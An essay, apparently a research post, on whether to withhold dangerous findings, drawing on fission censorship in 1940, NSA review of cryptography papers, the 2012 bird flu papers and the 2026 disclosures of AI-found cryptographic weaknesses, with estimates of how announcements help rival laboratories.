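French, German and British scientists stopped publishing on fission when war began in September 1939, but Americans continued. When Szilard pressed the US government's uranium committee in April 1940, an admiral suggested that physicists might censor themselves. Szilard had already withheld his own paper on nuclear reactors, and he persuaded several colleagues to do the same.

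That June an American journal printed a paper describing the first step towards making plutonium. Its authors hadn't seen the connection with bombs, and physicists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, at the University of Wisconsin, used his place on a National Research Council committee to ask journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee cleared the harmless papers and circulated the others among a few researchers. Breit told the authors to expect publication later, with the original date. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, though no law gave it that power. Breit had an easier task than Szilard because he needed the agreement of only a few editors, and because German troops were overrunning France, so people no longer thought the danger remote.

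One of the withheld results was Fermi and a student's finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. German scientists measured the absorption incorrectly and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing the result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The historian Mark Walker has since argued that the German army knew purer carbon would work but thought it too expensive, so the secret may have mattered less.

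The other result was a prediction by Louis Turner, at Princeton, that a reactor could turn common uranium into a new element suitable for bombs. He agreed to delay his paper, but the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had a similar idea in July 1940. A good theorist could work out Turner's idea, whereas the carbon result depended on a difficult measurement that other laboratories could get wrong.

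### What secrecy delayed and what uranium delayed

Early in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, then an air force lieutenant, looked through foreign journals for reactions to his work on fission. He found that papers on the subject had stopped appearing and that the leading nuclear physicists were no longer publishing at all. He concluded that they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin. Soviet intelligence had already obtained British documents about the bomb, so it is unclear how much his letter contributed to the Soviet decision to start a programme that year. But his inference was correct, and anyone with a good library could have made it. The censors would have had to keep printing plausible papers by the same people to hide the gap.

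Secrecy also failed against spies. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team at the American bomb laboratory in Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, a month before the Americans first tested it. The Soviet Union exploded a close copy in August 1949.

The Soviet Union still needed four years to build a bomb after it had the design. It spent most of that time finding uranium and building the reactors and factories to turn it into plutonium. In 1945 Soviet teams found about 100 tons of uranium in Germany. One of the bomb's designers later said this had saved about a year. Meanwhile, the United States and Britain were buying as much of the world's uranium ore as they could.

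Soviet scientists copied the American bomb, but they tested a better design of their own in 1951, so perfect secrecy about the American design would probably have delayed them by two years at most. The scarcity of materials such as uranium delayed them for longer. In AI, the closest equivalent of uranium is advanced chips, which are also easier to count and control than ideas about how to train a model.

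Congress tightened secrecy after the war with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which stopped American officials from sharing information about atomic weapons with any other country. The ban applied to Britain, which had helped develop the bomb and had wartime promises of continued cooperation. Senator Brien McMahon, who sponsored the Act, later told Winston Churchill that he hadn't known about those promises.

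Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested it in October 1952. Its scientists had brought much of the design home from Los Alamos in their heads, as Slater had done with the spinning machine, but they still needed reactors to make plutonium. The McMahon Act forced an ally to spend years duplicating American work, while the Soviet Union already had the design. Full cooperation resumed only in 1958, after Britain had built a hydrogen bomb.

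### Reviewing cryptography papers

Cryptography requires no scarce material. Between 1970 and 1974 mathematicians at GCHQ, a British intelligence agency, worked out how two people could communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. The agency told nobody outside the intelligence services. Two Americans, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, published the central idea in 1976, so keeping it secret had gained only a few years.

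In 1978 the US government put secrecy orders on two patent applications at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. One was for an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, and the other was for a voice scrambler by a group of amateurs in Seattle. The inventors could have gone to prison for describing their own work. After public protests, the government withdrew one order in June and the other in October. By then the dispute had brought the inventions far more attention than the patents would have.

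The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then sought a compromise. In 1981 a study group of academics and officials recommended that researchers voluntarily show the agency their papers before publishing. The agency could request changes, but authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

Most of the papers that researchers submitted to the NSA for voluntary review passed without objection. In 1989, however, the agency advised against publishing Ralph Merkle's paper on new ciphers. Xerox, his employer, agreed to withhold it, but somebody leaked a copy and an activist posted it online. Unlike Breit's physicists, who had feared a common enemy, many cryptographers thought the NSA itself was the threat.

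The NSA did much better with a secret that IBM had discovered. In 1974, while designing what became the government's standard cipher, IBM's researchers found a powerful attack called differential cryptanalysis. They strengthened the cipher against it and, at the NSA's request, kept the attack secret. Academics published it about sixteen years later and found that the standard cipher resisted it unusually well. IBM's changes had protected Americans who used the cipher all along, but designers elsewhere had no warning, and the attack easily broke the Japanese cipher FEAL. This difference suited the NSA, which wanted to read foreign messages.

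### The bird flu papers

By 2011 the H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. That year, groups led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin separately made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. In December a US biosecurity advisory board recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work.

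In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments to give governments time to decide what to do. The pause lasted a year.

The board's advice required a system for giving the missing details only to vaccine developers and health officials, but no such system existed. American officials worried that export rules and freedom-of-information law would hinder selective sharing, and nobody had agreed who would choose the recipients. In February, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

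In March the board reviewed revised versions, which explained the risks and benefits more clearly. Fouchier also clarified that his virus was less deadly to ferrets than many people had assumed. The board now supported publishing both papers, Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government had made him apply for an export licence.

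By Shevlane and Dafoe's criteria, the bird flu research was a hard case. Few attackers could have done the work themselves, but somewhat more might have been able to repeat it from full instructions. Supporters of publication argued that health agencies could watch wild viruses for the same warning signs, but critics doubted that monitoring was fast or wide enough to help much. There was also no fix equivalent to a software patch. No misuse is known, but as with GPT-2, that doesn't settle the dispute.

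The board also became involved very late. Fouchier had already described his result at a conference in September 2011, and reviewers and colleagues had seen the manuscripts. The US government has since put more effort into reviewing risky experiments before it funds them, when there is not yet a result to suppress.

### The weaknesses of December 2026

AI has now produced cryptographic results that pose the same choice. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, openly described two attacks that researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. One weakened HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents, and the other targeted a shortened version of AES, a cipher used almost everywhere. Neither attack affected a system in use, so publishing them gave attackers nothing they could use immediately.

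Later findings were more serious. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They had told the US government and consulted it on what to reveal. They are withholding the names of the algorithms, the methods and the exact dates of discovery. They consider the weaknesses no immediate threat to the public and recommend moving to post-quantum cryptography, newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. These standards rely on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses.

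The secret had been kept for months, according to an Axios article that interstice (2026) reposted as *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause the work, partly because China might steal it, but it is unclear whether all of them paused.

### What an announcement gives away

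A researcher who knows that a problem has a solution will search harder and give up later. When the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945, it showed Soviet physicists that an atomic bomb would work. Stalin greatly expanded the Soviet programme within weeks.

Suppose a hostile laboratory thinks there is a 10% chance that one of five common algorithms has a weakness it could find. Checking each algorithm would take a year, and a success would be worth 20 times the cost of a year's work. The first year has a 2% chance of success, so it is worth only 0.4 times its cost and the laboratory doesn't start. If someone announces that exactly one of the five has such a weakness, the first year's chance of success rises to 20% and it is worth four times its cost. The laboratory will need three years on average to find the weakness. If further hints rule out three of the algorithms, it will need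 only a year and a half.

Suppose users would take two years to replace all five algorithms after a warning. In the average case, they would finish before the laboratory if it knew only that a weakness existed, but not if it also had the hints.

Useful warnings tend to contain hints about the findings behind them, because people need to know what to replace. On 2 December the NSA published guidance for the operators of sensitive government networks. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the guidance listed several encryption methods to remove, including some that websites widely use. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare. Prince, who had been briefed on the findings, told people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two of the main families of encryption. The Financial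 Times then reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a common version of RSA.

Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, put such clues together by comparing the guidance with a list of older algorithms that the NSA still accepts for now. He concluded that the weakness lies in elliptic curves with shorter keys. Neither company has confirmed this, and his theory that the agency already knew is speculation. But foreign intelligence agencies can narrow the search too if a blogger can do it in two days using public documents.

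Saying less also has drawbacks. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how rumours that AI companies were hiding such discoveries had spread before the announcements. Some people even believed that AI had already cracked encryption. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cryptocurrencies plunged during a week of mixed messages, which left even security experts struggling to judge the danger. The joint statement was partly an attempt to calm people down.

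### Whether the replacement arrives in time

The companies could withhold the methods and still give useful advice because a replacement already existed. The US standards agency, NIST, published its first post-quantum standards in 2024, so users can move to them without knowing what is wrong with the old ones. A delay gives them time to make that move. In 1939 physicists could not have used a delay to build a defence against an atomic bomb, and in 2012 nobody could have vaccinated the world against a flu strain that didn't yet exist outside laboratories. Delay in those cases could postpone the danger but offered no obvious way to end it.

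The replacement could also be weak. In the same week as the NSA's warning, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on post-quantum standards, though independent cryptographers told Axios that it wasn't practical. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, emphasises agility, which means building systems so that their owners can quickly replace any algorithm that fails.

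Unlike patching a browser, switching to new encryption also doesn't make the old weaknesses harmless. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later, and new encryption can't protect messages they have already copied. If the weaknesses lead to a practical attack, the method will be dangerous for as long as those old messages matter, which could be decades for diplomatic or medical secrets. This is a case for withholding the methods long after users have switched.

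The government may try to gain more time by restricting the research itself. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reports that the agency is considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and limits on what commercial AI users can do. The second kind of limit was impossible in 1978, when mathematicians had no commercial AI models to help them. Anthropic and OpenAI are already strengthening their models' safeguards against requests for help with code-breaking. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser objects that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This objection is strong, at least against broad limits on academic work, because American rules would not bind Chinese laboratories or anyone running an open-weights model. Goldwasser also argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more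 cryptography* (2026) that attempts to break cryptography make it stronger.

Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned, starting with critical systems. Recent substitutes for withheld models took about five months to appear. The companies made their discoveries "in recent months", so if a similar delay applied here, another developer could have a model able to find the same weaknesses before Anthropic and OpenAI finish the move. This estimate is pessimistic, because finding new mathematics may be much harder than matching a model's score on simulated attacks, and turning a weakness into a working attack may take enormous computing power. But most organisations have fewer engineers than Anthropic and OpenAI, and many will still be using the old algorithms after June 2027.
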